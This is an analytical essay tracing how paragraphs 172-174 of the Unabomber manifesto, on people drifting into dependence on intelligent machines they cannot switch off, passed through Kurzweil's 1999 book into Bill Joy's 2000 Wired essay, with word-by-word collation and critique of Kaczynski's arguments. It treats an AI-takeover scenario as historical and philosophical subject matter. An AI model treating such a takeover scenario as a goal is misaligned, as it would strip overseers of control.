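# How a passage from the Unabomber manifesto passed through Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book into Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

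## The essay, the book and the manifesto

*Why the future doesn't need us*, by Bill Joy, is an essay about the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy abbreviates as GNR. Wired, an American technology magazine, ran it as the cover story of its April 2000 issue. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that the three technologies could cause human extinction. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous, and with it the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

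Near the start of the essay, Joy quotes a passage of about 600 words on how people could drift into depending on intelligent machines until they no longer dared to turn them off. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs. The passage comes from paragraphs 172 to 174 of his long tract against industrial society, "Industrial Society and Its Future", better known as the Unabomber manifesto. Joy found it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that he first came across in a hotel bar.

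### The hotel bar

Joy dates his unease to the day he met Kurzweil, in the autumn of 1998, when both men were speaking at Telecosm, the technology writer George Gilder's conference. Joy does not say where it took place, but *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (Dembski, 2021) puts it at Lake Tahoe. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, moderated the conference's discussion of Kurzweil's book. He remembers that the baseball players Sammy Sosa and Mark McGwire were competing for the home run lead at the time, so the month was probably September.

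Joy had missed Kurzweil's talk and the panel that followed with Kurzweil and John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. Joy was sitting with Searle in the bar when Kurzweil came over, and the two resumed their argument. Kurzweil held that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or "fuse with robots or something like that", as Joy recalls it. Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious.

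In Joy's account, the exchange was about whether sentient robots were feasible rather than whether they were dangerous. Joy had always considered them science fiction, but Kurzweil, whose record as an inventor he respected, argued that they were a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of his book, which was still a few months from publication. It described a future in which people gain near immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome, and he was most troubled by the passage from Kaczynski.

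Kurzweil's own recollections fit this account, apart from one date. In *The 21st Century* (2001), the text of a talk from November 2000, he mentions the conversation "in a bar in Lake Tahoe" and guesses that it set Joy on his course. He had expected his exchanges with Searle to cause more controversy. In a panel discussion printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that Joy had picked up on the book's darker scenarios and had come out with his article "about eight months later". In fact, the April issue of Wired came out about a year and a half after the conversation in the bar and some fifteen months after the book.

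### Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec

As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, Joy wrote software that grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and a text editor, vi, that programmers were still using decades later. He helped found Sun in 1982, worked there on microprocessors and the technologies that became the programming language Java, and co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology. This record had a lot to do with the essay's reception. In a news story about the essay dated 13 March, the reporter John Markoff (2000) pointed out that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy was an unusual person to issue one, and Fortune magazine's 6 March issue had carried a much more optimistic cover article by him, "Digital Wonders".

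Kurzweil was more an inventor than a forecaster. Jacob Weisberg, introducing him at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), credited him with the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and the first text-to-speech synthesizer. Kurzweil had started four companies by the time Viking published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in January 1999. Its boldest forecast, in Dembski's summary, was that within about thirty years people would scan their brains, upload the scans to computers and live on as software.

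The second long quotation near the start of Joy's essay is by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Joy calls him one of the leaders of the field and a founder of the world's largest robotics research program. In his book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, Moravec argued that robots would eventually succeed human beings. On 1 April 2000, he, Kurzweil and Joy took part in a Stanford symposium led by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, as The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) reported.

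### The bombings and the forced publication

Kaczynski was in prison by then. He was a mathematician who had given up teaching and built a cabin near Lincoln, Montana, where, according to Smithsonian Magazine, he lived without electricity or indoor plumbing. He sent or planted bombs for 17 years. TIME (2013) dates the first attack to 25 May 1978, when a security guard at Northwestern University was hurt opening a suspicious package. Investigators attributed sixteen bombs to Kaczynski, which killed three people and injured 23. One killed Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, at his home in New Jersey in December 1994. Another killed Gilbert Murray, president of the California Forestry Association, in Sacramento the following April. The injured included the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. Joy writes that he felt he could easily have been the next target, and he calls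 Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane.

The manifesto got into print because its author threatened to kill again. The Washington Post received the manuscript on 28 June 1995, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Kaczynski, who had not yet been identified, gave the Post and The New York Times 90 days and promised to stop killing if one of them published the whole text. Otherwise, the two publishers said in a joint statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Papers Publish Unabomber’s Manuscript*, he threatened to send a bomb to an unspecified destination "with intent to kill". He also wanted space for three sequels of 3,000 words over the next three years, and reserved the right to commit "non-lethal sabotage" if he did not get it.

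Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh recommended publication on grounds of public safety. On Tuesday 19 September 1995 the Post distributed the manifesto, about 35,000 words, as an eight-page section in all 850,000 copies. The Times shared the cost but did not print the text, because only the Post had the machinery to put a separate section into every copy. Later writers often miss this distinction. Joy writes in a footnote that the two papers published the manifesto "jointly, under duress", which fairly describes the decision but not the printing.

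Critics said at the time that the papers had given in to blackmail. Arthur Sulzberger, the publisher of the Times, thought it was a good bargain if it stopped the killing, and investigators hoped that a reader would recognize the style. Kaczynski's brother David did, and he approached the FBI through a lawyer in January 1996. Agents arrested Kaczynski that April. In May 1998, a few months before Joy walked into the bar at Lake Tahoe, Kaczynski began a sentence of life without parole. When Kurzweil quoted him, it was therefore already public knowledge that he had written the manifesto and how it had come to be published.

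### The chain of copies

The publishers described what they printed as the "unaltered manuscript", so the Post supplement is the natural starting point for tracing the passage through later copies. A small Berkeley publisher released a paperback within a month, without Kaczynski's consent, and the text spread on the web.

| Date | Where the passage appears | Where it was taken from |
|---|---|---|
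| 19 September 1995 | The manifesto, in a supplement to The Washington Post | Kaczynski's manuscript |
| After September 1995 | Copies of the manifesto on the web | The newspaper text, or another copy of it |
| January 1999 | Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | A copy of the manifesto |
| April 2000 | Joy, *Why the future doesn't need us* | Kurzweil's preprint or the finished book |
| From July 2000 | Later quoters | Joy's essay, in at least some cases |

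Joy confirms the link to Kurzweil in a footnote that begins "The passage Kurzweil quotes", and he cites Gelernter's memoir for the dispute over publication. Nothing in the essay suggests that he consulted the manifesto directly. He first read the passage in the partial preprint, but later gave friends "Kurzweil's book" to see how they reacted to it, so the wording in Wired could have come from either.

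At least one reader left Kurzweil out as early as July 2000, when Wired printed a selection of letters about Joy's essay. Amy Larkin, an executive producer, repeats a sentence of the passage in her letter to make a point about cars. She correctly writes that Joy "quotes Ted Kaczynski", but she doesn't mention Kurzweil, whose book was Joy's source.

Joy took his Moravec extract directly from Moravec's book *Robot*. He says that he found the book at around the time he was showing people the Kaczynski quotation, and that it gave him more material to try out on them. The essay thus has two long quotations, close together, about machines displacing people, and Joy copied only the Kaczynski one from Kurzweil's book. Joy's account is the only evidence for how he found *Robot*, but he had no obvious reason to invent it, and he was open about taking the other passage from Kurzweil.

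### Why the route matters

A great many people read Joy's essay. Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) reports that reactions arrived by email, fax and phone within hours. Wired had reason to promote its cover story, but people with less at stake also described a large response. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post by a disappointed critic, counted replies from 85 readers over about ten pages of the July issue and found most of them favorable. Virginia Postrel, who thought Joy's proposals naive and totalitarian, complained in Reason that television bookers and editorial writers were taking notice of him. By 2002 Kurzweil was speaking of about ten thousand articles.

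Teachers also used the essay. Wired printed letters from a high school mathematics teacher in Colorado who was using it in class and from a class of 14-year-olds in Piacenza, Italy. Oregon State University's *Discussion Questions for "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"*, a worksheet that cites the essay as accessed in 2012, opens with the question of what authority Joy has to write on technology. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, James Pethokoukis, who does not admire the essay either, ranks it among the most famous articles Wired has published and notes that social media users keep rediscovering it.

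The manifesto also had a huge first printing, so the number of copies doesn't show where most readers found the passage. Its position in each text probably matters more. In the manifesto, a reader has to get through 171 numbered paragraphs before reaching it, and the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, reviewing the manifesto in The Nation, predicted that only the most dedicated would stay awake past the opening. In Wired, the passage comes within the first few paragraphs of Joy's essay. Many people who know these 600 words probably know them from Joy and have never opened the manifesto, though this is only a guess. Their understanding of the passage would then depend on what Kurzweil and Joy copied and what each of them wrote around it.

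Secondhand quotation means quoting a text from a later work that quotes it, without going back to the original. Joy did this twice with Kurzweil's book. He quoted the Kaczynski passage from it, and he repeated a remark by the computer designer Danny Hillis, about living to 200 in a body of silicon, that he says he saw there.

Collation means comparing copies of a text word by word to find out who copied from whom. Joy wrote that he saw some merit "in the reasoning in this single passage". In his news story, Markoff ended the quotation at "reasoning", cutting the words that limited Joy's concession to three paragraphs of a very long manifesto. If a later writer's quotation stops there too, the later writer probably got the sentence from Markoff. A departure from the original that appears in more than one copy, as this one would, is called a shared variant.

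Framing is what a quoting author puts around a quotation, such as the heading, the introduction, the writer's name, and any comment or reply. In Kurzweil's book, readers have to turn the page after the passage to learn who wrote it. Joy used to hand the book to his friends and watch their faces as they found out.

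## The machine passage in the 1995 manifesto

In the manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), the machine passage comes near the start of a short chapter called "The Future" (paragraphs 171 to 179). Kaczynski wrote under the pen name FC and used "we", as if he were speaking for a group. He begins the passage by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building intelligent machines that can do everything better than people can. Large, highly organized systems of machines would then presumably do all the work, and no human effort would be necessary. In his view, people might then either let the machines make all their own decisions without oversight or keep control of them.

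### Drift into dependence

Paragraph 173 is about machines that make their own decisions. Kaczynski thinks nobody can guess how such machines would behave, so he says only that the human race would be at their mercy. He expects readers to object that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all their power. He replies that machines could gain control without a voluntary handover or a revolt, because people might "drift" into such dependence that they would have no practical choice but to accept whatever the machines decided.

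Kaczynski attributes the drift to society and its problems becoming more complex while machines become more intelligent. People let machines make more of their decisions, simply because the machines get better results. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running may become too complex for human beings to make intelligently. At that stage, he writes, the machines will be in "effective control". People won't be able to turn the machines off, because they will depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

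By the end of this story, people have lost both the skill to run their society and the ability to survive without the machines. Either loss could happen without the other. A city depends on its water supply even if its engineers understand every valve. Few people can follow how a chess program chooses a move, but nobody would die if it stopped. Kaczynski needs both losses to describe a situation that people can neither manage nor leave.

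Kaczynski's argument relies less on a forecast about artificial intelligence than paragraph 172 suggests. He starts by supposing that machines can do everything better than people, but he doesn't really need to. People could drift into dependence on machines that were better only at the most important decisions, such as how to distribute food or electricity, and worse than people at much else.

Kaczynski had already made much the same argument about technology in general. In paragraph 127 he says that cars were at first optional and took nothing away from people who walked, but cities then spread out until most people had to drive or take public transport to get to work or the shops. He argues that each advance, such as electricity or the telephone, looks desirable by itself, and that only the sum of them takes away people's control over their lives. He says control of human behavior will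 come about in the same way, through "social evolution" rather than a calculated decision by the authorities.

A note to paragraph 128 illustrates the idea with a game of chess. A grand master looking over Mr. A's shoulder does him a favor by pointing out a good move. If the grand master tells him every move, each piece of advice is still a favor, but there is no longer any point in Mr. A's playing. Mr. A could still send the grand master away, whereas the people described in paragraph 173 can no longer get rid of the machines.

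### Rule by an elite

In paragraph 174, Kaczynski considers the other possibility, that human beings keep control of the machines. The average man might then control his own car or personal computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. Kaczynski says that this is already the case, but that with intelligent machines, better techniques would give the elite more control over the masses, and the masses would be "superfluous" because their work would no longer be needed.

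Kaczynski argues that the fate of the masses would depend on the character of the elite. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or other psychological or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after them instead, an outcome that takes up about half of Kaczynski's paragraph. The rulers would meet everyone's physical needs, raise children under "psychologically hygienic conditions", provide wholesome hobbies and send anyone who was dissatisfied for "treatment". Life would be so purposeless that the rulers would have to engineer people to tolerate it. Kaczynski concludes that these people might be happy but would not be free, and would have the status of domestic animals.

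### The power process

According to paragraph 174, the engineering would have to remove people's "need for the power process" or redirect it into a harmless hobby. Kaczynski defines this need in paragraph 33 as a human need, probably biological in origin, to have goals, make an effort to reach them and succeed in reaching at least some of them. He adds that most people also need autonomy, meaning that they direct the effort themselves.

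For Kaczynski, then, getting what one wants is not enough. He imagines a man who can have anything by wishing for it. The man has a lot of fun at first, then becomes bored and demoralized, and may end up clinically depressed. Kaczynski cites history as evidence, saying that leisured aristocracies tend to become decadent, while those that have to fight for their position do not. He adds that people who constantly fail to reach their goals also suffer. Autonomy doesn't require working alone, since half a dozen people who agree on a goal and reach it together can all satisfy the need. They can't satisfy it under rigid orders from above, or in a group so large that no member's part in the decision matters.

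Kaczynski then sorts human drives into three groups: those that people can satisfy with minimal effort, those that take serious effort, and those that they can't satisfy however hard they try. Only the second group serves the power process, and he thinks modern society leaves little room for it. Most people get food and shelter by holding down a job, which mainly takes obedience. No amount of individual effort will protect them from a badly run nuclear plant or a government economist's mistake. Kaczynski regards the lack of room for the power process as the most important cause of modern society's psychological problems.

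Kaczynski says people make up for the loss with "surrogate activities", in which they pursue goals they set themselves merely to have something to work toward. His example is Emperor Hirohito's research in marine biology. If Hirohito had needed all his time and wits to get food and shelter, Kaczynski argues, he would not have felt deprived by knowing too little about the anatomy of sea animals. Kaczynski also counts sport, most science and the pursuit of wealth as surrogate activities, and he thinks many people find them less satisfying than real goals.

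Intelligent machines would take this process to its end, because meeting physical needs would require no effort. In Kaczynski's theory, the "wholesome hobby" in paragraph 174 is a surrogate activity, which is why he writes that life under kind rulers would "of course" be purposeless. A reader who doubts the theory has no reason to find this obvious. Plenty of people care deeply about music or mathematics and don't seem to miss the struggle for food.

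### What the passage was for

Kaczynski wanted to prevent the future he describes, and he said it might never come. In paragraph 171, he asks readers to suppose that industrial society survives the next several decades and that people get the bugs out of it, then says he will consider "several possibilities". The machine passage, which begins with the word "First", presents the first of these.

The supposition is a concession to Kaczynski's opponents. In "The Future" he grants, for the sake of argument, that the system could be made to run smoothly, and tries to show that the result would still be intolerable. In the previous chapter, "Human Suffering", he ridicules the "technophiles" who say that science will end famine and make everybody happy. He admits there that a sudden breakdown of the system would kill many people, because the world's population can no longer feed itself without advanced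 technology. He defends working for a breakdown anyway, arguing that a later collapse would be worse because the system would be bigger, that freedom and dignity may matter more than a long life, and that the system's survival might cause just as much suffering.

After the machine passage, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists fail to develop artificial intelligence. Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, leaving a growing surplus of less able workers. Those who kept their jobs would need ever more training and have to be ever more docile, like "cells of a giant organism". In paragraph 176 he combines the scenarios, with machines doing the important work while people keep busy shining each other's shoes and driving each other around in taxis. He calls this contemptible and doubts that many people would find it fulfilling.

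In paragraph 177 he acknowledges that he has not covered every possibility, but says he can think of no plausible one that is more palatable. If the system lasts another 40 to 100 years, he expects people to be more dependent than ever on large organizations and, to a significant extent, engineered. He thinks genetic engineering will probably have transformed the human race beyond recognition within a few centuries. In paragraph 179, a single sentence, he concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system" and accept the consequences.

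The next chapter, "Strategy", takes up a program from paragraph 166, where Kaczynski sets two tasks for those who hate the industrial system. They should increase its stresses until it breaks down or becomes weak enough for a revolution, and they should spread an ideology that will keep anyone from rebuilding it. He wants factories destroyed and technical books burned. In paragraph 180 he calls technological progress a "reckless ride into the unknown" that people can still stop. Two paragraphs later he says that he has no illusions about creating an ideal society and aims only to destroy the existing one. The machine passage supports this program by ruling out one way technology might turn out well.

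The surrounding text also changes the meaning of the line about suicide, which on its own is a warning about a trap people should avoid. By Kaczynski's reckoning, the world couldn't feed itself without advanced technology, so people were already in much the same trap, and he favored switching off the machines. That would be possible but would cause terrible harm, and he was prepared for other people to suffer it.

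Many readers never saw this context, even before Kurzweil's book. *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996), an essay in the Detroit anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate*, says that few people had read more than excerpts of the manifesto in print.

### Better by whose standard?

In Kaczynski's account, the drift begins because machines' decisions bring "better results", but he doesn't say by what standard. The standard hardly matters when everyone wants the same thing, such as a reliable electricity supply. But closing a rural hospital sets some people's interests against others', and a more intelligent machine can't settle whose interests should count for more. Someone has to set the goals, and whoever does so keeps some control. Kaczynski's own chess story shows the difficulty, since being told every move improves Mr. A's play but spoils the game for him.

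The drift could still happen as long as people think the results are better by the measures they happen to use, such as cost, speed or the number of errors. A manager who judges a hospital by its costs will hand decisions to a machine that lowers those costs, whether or not this serves the hospital's purpose. This fits Kaczynski's claim in paragraph 119 that the needs of the system already come before those of human beings.

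Competition adds to the pressure. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen rejects Kaczynski's theory as a whole but agrees that technological progress is an arms race. If one group declines to use a technology, others will use it and gain an advantage. So although disagreement about what counts as "better" gives people a reason to resist the drift, it may not be enough to stop it.

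Kaczynski is less convincing when he infers that machines will be in control because people can no longer make the decisions themselves. People often control what they could not do themselves. A patient can't perform an operation, but can ask for a second opinion, refuse consent or find another surgeon. Judging a result is often easier than producing it. Kaczynski would have to show that people will also lose the ability to judge, and he gives no argument for that in paragraph 173. He could reply that judgment is of little use without an alternative. If the same connected systems run a country's food, power and money, people may see that things are going badly and still not know which decision to reverse or whom else to ask.

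### Could people back out gradually?

In paragraph 173, Kaczynski considers only turning the machines off. If people become dependent on machines by small steps, they might also be able to reverse this gradually. A country could keep staff trained to run its power grid by hand and take decisions back from machines one at a time, starting where mistakes would do the least harm.

Kaczynski's answer is elsewhere in the manifesto, in paragraph 129, where he claims that technological progress within a given society goes in only one direction. Once people depend on an innovation, they can never again do without it, unless a more advanced one replaces it. The exception makes this claim hard to test. Many countries gave up leaded gasoline and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but they had substitutes for both, so he could say these cases fit his rule.

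He also argues from motivation and politics. He predicts that reformers will relax after a victory while scientists stay busy in their laboratories. In paragraph 167 he calls it naive to expect an orderly phasing out of technology, especially since the technophiles "will fight stubbornly at every step". That forecast may well be right, but resistance from one side doesn't show that the other must lose.

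The arms race is a better reason. A company or an army that takes decisions back from its machines immediately loses ground to its rivals. Kaczynski developed the point in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, a book he published from prison in 2016. In Moen's summary, he argued that competition eliminates moderates, since those who use only renewable energy leave more fossil fuel for their competitors.

But the same reasoning counts against Kaczynski's own remedy, an anti-technology revolution. Moen points out that the revolution would seemingly have to be coordinated across every country, because any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage over the rest. Kaczynski's answer was that a collapse in the United States would disrupt the whole world economy and give revolutionaries elsewhere their chance. That answer relies heavily on a forecast, yet he also held that no society can predict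 its own behavior for long. And if all countries could agree to give up industry, they could presumably also agree to rely a little less on machines.

### Control by the public

In paragraph 174, Kaczynski assumes that if human beings keep control of the machines, a tiny elite will hold that control. The only reason he gives there is that an elite controls large systems today. He doesn't mention the possibility of public control through elections, courts or regulators.

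Kaczynski had dismissed voting earlier, in paragraph 117. He argues that when a decision affects a million people, each has on average only a one-millionth share in it, and he adds in a note that one or two votes rarely decide an election. But a million voters can together remove a government, so his argument doesn't show that an elite could do whatever it liked, though it may well show that voting does little for anyone's power process. He also says in paragraph 163 that the few people with real power will probably have very little freedom, since they will keep their positions only by staying within narrow limits. It is hard to see how people in that position could "simply decide" to exterminate everyone else.

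Kaczynski has a stronger case when he claims that the masses will be superfluous. In paragraph 119 he writes that the system provides people with food because it couldn't function if everyone starved. Rulers also need workers and soldiers, who have some hold over them because they can strike or refuse to fight. That hold would be gone if machines did all the work, including the fighting, and elections and courts might not survive long without it. Kaczynski doesn't spell this out, but it follows naturally from what he writes. The public would then have to secure its control of the machines while rulers still needed its labor.

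Even secure public control would not prevent the drift into dependence on machines. Voters and legislators would have the same reasons as anyone else to hand decisions to machines that got better results. An elite would too, so rule by an elite could turn into rule by machines. The omission of public control is therefore a serious gap in paragraph 174, but it only slightly weakens paragraph 173.

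### Happy but not free

Kaczynski expects readers to recoil from the life that the soft-hearted liberals provide, although the people who live it have everything they need and may be happy. Whether it is a bad life depends on how much freedom and struggle are worth compared with happiness. Moen thinks Kaczynski's whole case depends on value judgments of this kind, which Kaczynski neither states nor defends.

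Moen mainly objects that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology but not its benefits. Life expectancy at birth, for example, has more than doubled worldwide since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski concedes that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but adds that he could accept the risk stoically because disease is nobody's fault. Moen asks why people today couldn't be just as stoical about the threats they face. Kaczynski even refuses to count the freedom to live in the wild, as he did himself, because society grants it. Moen argues that industrial society can't be judged favorably by such standards.

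This objection is strong against the manifesto as a whole, but weaker against its picture of the good shepherds. People who are glad to have antibiotics might still object to rulers who treat dissatisfaction as an illness and alter their subjects until it goes away. To object, they need only think that being content is not all that matters. They don't have to accept the theory of the power process or prefer life before industry.

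Moen also objects that Kaczynski leaves humanity only two futures if it doesn't return to pre-industrial life: eradication, or a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Moen finds no argument for this, and thinks it is hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's belief that societies can't predict their own behavior. Kaczynski was a little more careful in the manifesto, where he wrote that his scenarios were not exhaustive and declined to guess what would happen if machines made all the decisions. But he treated the scenarios as nearly exhaustive when he concluded that the system had to go.

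Moen quotes paragraph 174 but not 173, and he doesn't discuss the drift into dependence as a separate argument. He also takes a clause from paragraph 176 out of context. Kaczynski wrote there that people with nothing but pointless busywork would turn to drugs, crime and cults unless someone engineered them to accept it. Moen writes that Kaczynski thinks eradication is likely unless someone engineers people to adapt.

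Moen's criticism doesn't answer all of Kaczynski's worries. People can't control what they can't predict, and even with better predictions they would find it hard to coordinate. Moen prefers the remedies of Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, philosophers who favor using technology to enhance humans but share some of these worries. They recommend research on risks to humanity's existence, stronger institutions, and international cooperation to regulate new technologies. Moen admits it is hard to say how feasible this is.

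Kaczynski had already rejected such measures in paragraph 133, where he writes that no law, institution or ethical code can give permanent protection against technology, because social arrangements always break down eventually while technical advances remain. But permanence is a very high standard, and a law that holds for fifty years before people renew or replace it still does good during that time.

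### Kaczynski's sources

The manifesto has 36 notes, but none for the section "The Future". Kaczynski attached one to paragraph 154 and the next to paragraph 184. Critics noticed early on that he acknowledged few of his predecessors. According to Fifth Estate, Kirkpatrick Sale complained in his review in The Nation that Kaczynski failed to cite the long Luddite tradition or modern critics of technology such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul.

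The best evidence about what Kaczynski had read comes from his own papers. Sean Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, used archives at the University of Michigan and Pennsylvania Western University, which hold many of Kaczynski's letters and copies of much of what the FBI took from his cabin. Fleming found that the manifesto's critique of technology comes mainly from Ellul, a French sociologist. The ideas of the power process and surrogate activities come from the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. "Oversocialization", Kaczynski's word for excessive training in social norms, appears to come from the biologist René Dubos, and the idea of "wild nature" from the environmental historian Roderick Nash. Sale was therefore right to identify Ellul's absence from the manifesto, which was a large omission.

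According to an earlier study by Fleming, excerpted in UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021), the manifesto makes five main claims: technology is a single, self-perpetuating system outside human control; people are badly adapted to life in it; its development will end in humanity's destruction or total subordination; only a revolution can prevent this; and left-wing activism distracts people from the problem. The machine passage belongs with the claim about destruction or subordination.

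No source is known for the machine passage itself, and Fleming doesn't suggest one. Kaczynski may have worked it out by applying what he had written about cars and telephones to intelligent machines, but this is only a guess based on how similar the arguments are. Fleming gives good reason to be wary of such guesses. Another scholar had placed the manifesto in a tradition of anti-industrial thought on the German right, but Fleming found no sign that Kaczynski had read the relevant authors.

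One note shows that Kaczynski had come across the idea of machines displacing people. It quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon, from the August 1987 issue of Omni, as saying that robots would one day be to humans as humans are to dogs, and that he was "rooting for the machines". Fifth Estate picked out the quotation in 1996 and asked whether Shannon or the bomber was the madman. Shannon's comparison with dogs resembles the one with domestic animals at the end of paragraph 174, although there the masters are human. But Kaczynski attached the note to paragraph 152, as an exception to his claim that control over human behavior will probably come about without any wish to restrict freedom. He didn't mention Shannon in the later passage on machines.

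## How the wording changed from newspaper to web to book to magazine

Kurzweil and Joy reprinted the machine passage almost word for word. Kurzweil's text, about 600 words long, has one word that The Washington Post did not print and lacks three that it did. Joy then dropped one more word and moved another. These differences help show where each man got his text, because people who copy a text usually copy its mistakes too.

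### The newspaper and the web copies

The comparison has to start with the Post's supplement of 19 September 1995, a scan of which preserves FC's text as readers first saw it. The Post published corrections three days later and included them in its online edition. The machine passage has the same wording in the supplement and the online edition, so the corrections can't explain why Kurzweil's and Joy's versions differ from the supplement.

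Other copies are less reliable, even ones that look careful. A copy of FC's text on a server at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a heading that identifies it as the Post's "Separate Pullout". In paragraph 173, the Post printed "machines", as Kurzweil and Joy did, but the MIT copy has "turn the machine off". Anyone who relied on this copy would wrongly think that Kurzweil had changed the word. Its other errors, such as "Iffe-expectancy", "sutfering" and "waihng", suggest that someone scanned the newspaper with software that confused letters with similar shapes.

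A copy on a server at Brock University in Ontario has different faults. Its title, *The Unibomber Manifesto*, misspells the nickname, and its text contains the typing errors "amke", "toelrate" and "breakdwon". The typist also repeatedly lost their place. In paragraph 16, Kaczynski complains that the leftist wants society to "solve everyone's problems for them, satisfy everyone's needs for them". The Brock copy has only "solve everyone's needs for them", presumably because the typist skipped from one "everyone's" to the next.

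A similar jump in paragraph 182 removed the sentence in which Kaczynski says he has no illusions about creating an ideal society. In paragraph 196, a sentence about the world economy appears twice, first full of errors and then correct, as if someone had retyped it and forgotten to delete the first attempt.

### The passage in four texts

The table lists every difference in wording among the Post's supplement, the Brock copy, Kurzweil's book and Joy's essay, in the order they occur. It leaves out differences in punctuation, except for one missing apostrophe.

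| Post | Brock copy | Kurzweil | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "better than" | "better that" | "better than" | "better than" |
| "all power" | "all the power" | "all the power" | "all the power" |
| "machines' decisions" | "machines decisions" | "machines' decisions" | "machines' decisions" |
| "and as machines become" | "and machines become" | "and machines become" | "and machines become" |
| "more and more of their decisions" | "more of their decision" | "more of their decisions" | "more of their decisions" |
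| "better results" | "better result" | "better results" | "better results" |
| "his car or his" | "his car of his" | "his car or his" | "his car or his" |
| "two differences" | "two difference" | "two differences" | "two differences" |
| "they may simply" | "the may simply" | "they may simply" | "they may simply" |
| "elite consists" | "elite consist" | "elite consists" | "elite consists" |
| "or to make them" | "or to make them" | "or to make them" | "or make them" |
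| "most certainly will not be" | "most certainly will not be" | "most certainly will not be" | "will most certainly not be" |

Kurzweil's wording differs from the Post's in three places: it has "all the power", lacks the second "as", and has "more of their decisions". The Brock copy has the same three changes. One match could be a coincidence, since anyone might add a "the" or skip from one "more" to the next, but three are hard to put down to chance. Kurzweil's text and the Brock copy almost certainly go back to a common source, which somebody had already copied inaccurately from the newspaper.

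The Brock copy of the passage also has eight errors that are not in Kurzweil's book. A proofreader would notice all eight, such as "the may simply decide", without looking at the original. The three changes that Kurzweil's book does have all leave good English. One would expect this pattern if someone had tidied up a poor transcription without checking it against the Post.

People do correct errors in copies of the manifesto. In a version of FC's manifesto on a University of California, Davis, server, an editor who signs as "PR" explains in a 2019 note that the text began as a web version and that PR "corrected a number of typos". Alternatively, the common source may never have had the eight errors, and the Brock typist or someone earlier may have added them. Kurzweil's text would then come from a cleaner transcription that needed no correction. The table is consistent with both explanations.

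If Kurzweil did start from a faulty copy, he may have corrected it by reading it aloud. Shortly before he quotes the passage, he writes that he can now dictate the rest of the book with his company's speech-recognition software. Someone reading "two difference" aloud would probably say "two differences". Dictation might also explain a slip in a shorter quotation from paragraph 121, where medical science depends on "programs in chemistry". The Brock copy has "progress in chemistry", which makes better sense. But this is only a guess, and pasting the text would have been easier.

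### Was the common source on the web?

The wording doesn't prove that the common source was a web page. Whoever typed the Brock copy could have worked from the 1995 Berkeley paperback, and Kurzweil could have owned one. Other publications also received copies of Kaczynski's manuscript, so the three changes might even go back to it, if the Post misprinted those places. But the Post checked its text closely enough to publish corrections within days, and it corrected none of the three.

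Kurzweil probably got the passage from the web, since he cites a web page for the manifesto. In note 22 to his eighth chapter, he writes that the full text is available "on numerous web pages" and gives the address of one, a file called uni.txt on a server at Northern Illinois University. He doesn't say that he copied the passage from that file.

The Northern Illinois file could settle much of this. If it has all three changes, it is either Kurzweil's source or closely related to it. If it has "all power" and the rest of the Post's wording, he took the passage from somewhere else. The file could also show who did the proofreading. If it has the three changes and none of the Brock copy's errors, Kurzweil had little to correct.

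Digital copies of Kurzweil's book also introduce errors. One omits a full stop and a comma from the machine passage and starts a sentence with a small letter. The three changes are very unlikely to be errors of this kind, because Joy's essay contains all three with the punctuation intact. He worked from the preprint or the finished book, long before anyone made that digital copy.

### Joy's copy

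The table supports what Joy says about his source. If he had looked up the passage in the Post's supplement or on its website, he would have found "all power" and "more and more of their decisions". Judging by the wording alone, he could have used a tidied web copy like the one behind Kurzweil's text. But he also reproduced the heading Kurzweil had put above the passage, which is not in the manifesto.

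Joy's two further changes, "or make them" and "will most certainly not be", could have come from Kurzweil's preprint, from Joy or from the editors at Wired. The preprint is the least likely source, because Kurzweil's finished book has the Post's wording in both places. The preprint would have had to depart from that wording, and someone would have had to restore it before publication. Anyone restoring it from an accurate text would probably have noticed the missing "and more" too.

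That leaves Joy or Wired as the source of the two changes, the dropped "to" and the moved adverb. Someone retyping a long passage could easily make either by mistake. An editor might also have moved the adverb to smooth the sentence, although editors usually leave quotations alone. The essay's web text has errors that probably date from its conversion, such as "adystopian scenario". Only the printed April 2000 issue can show whether the two changes were already in the magazine.

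The changes can also help identify the source of later quotations. A quotation that contains "or make them" and "will most certainly not be" probably came from Joy, directly or through another writer. One that contains "all the power" but neither of Joy's changes could have come from Kurzweil's book or a web copy. This method works only if the quotation includes the sentences that changed. The line about suicide doesn't help, because Kurzweil and Joy both reproduced it exactly.

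### Do any of the changes alter the meaning?

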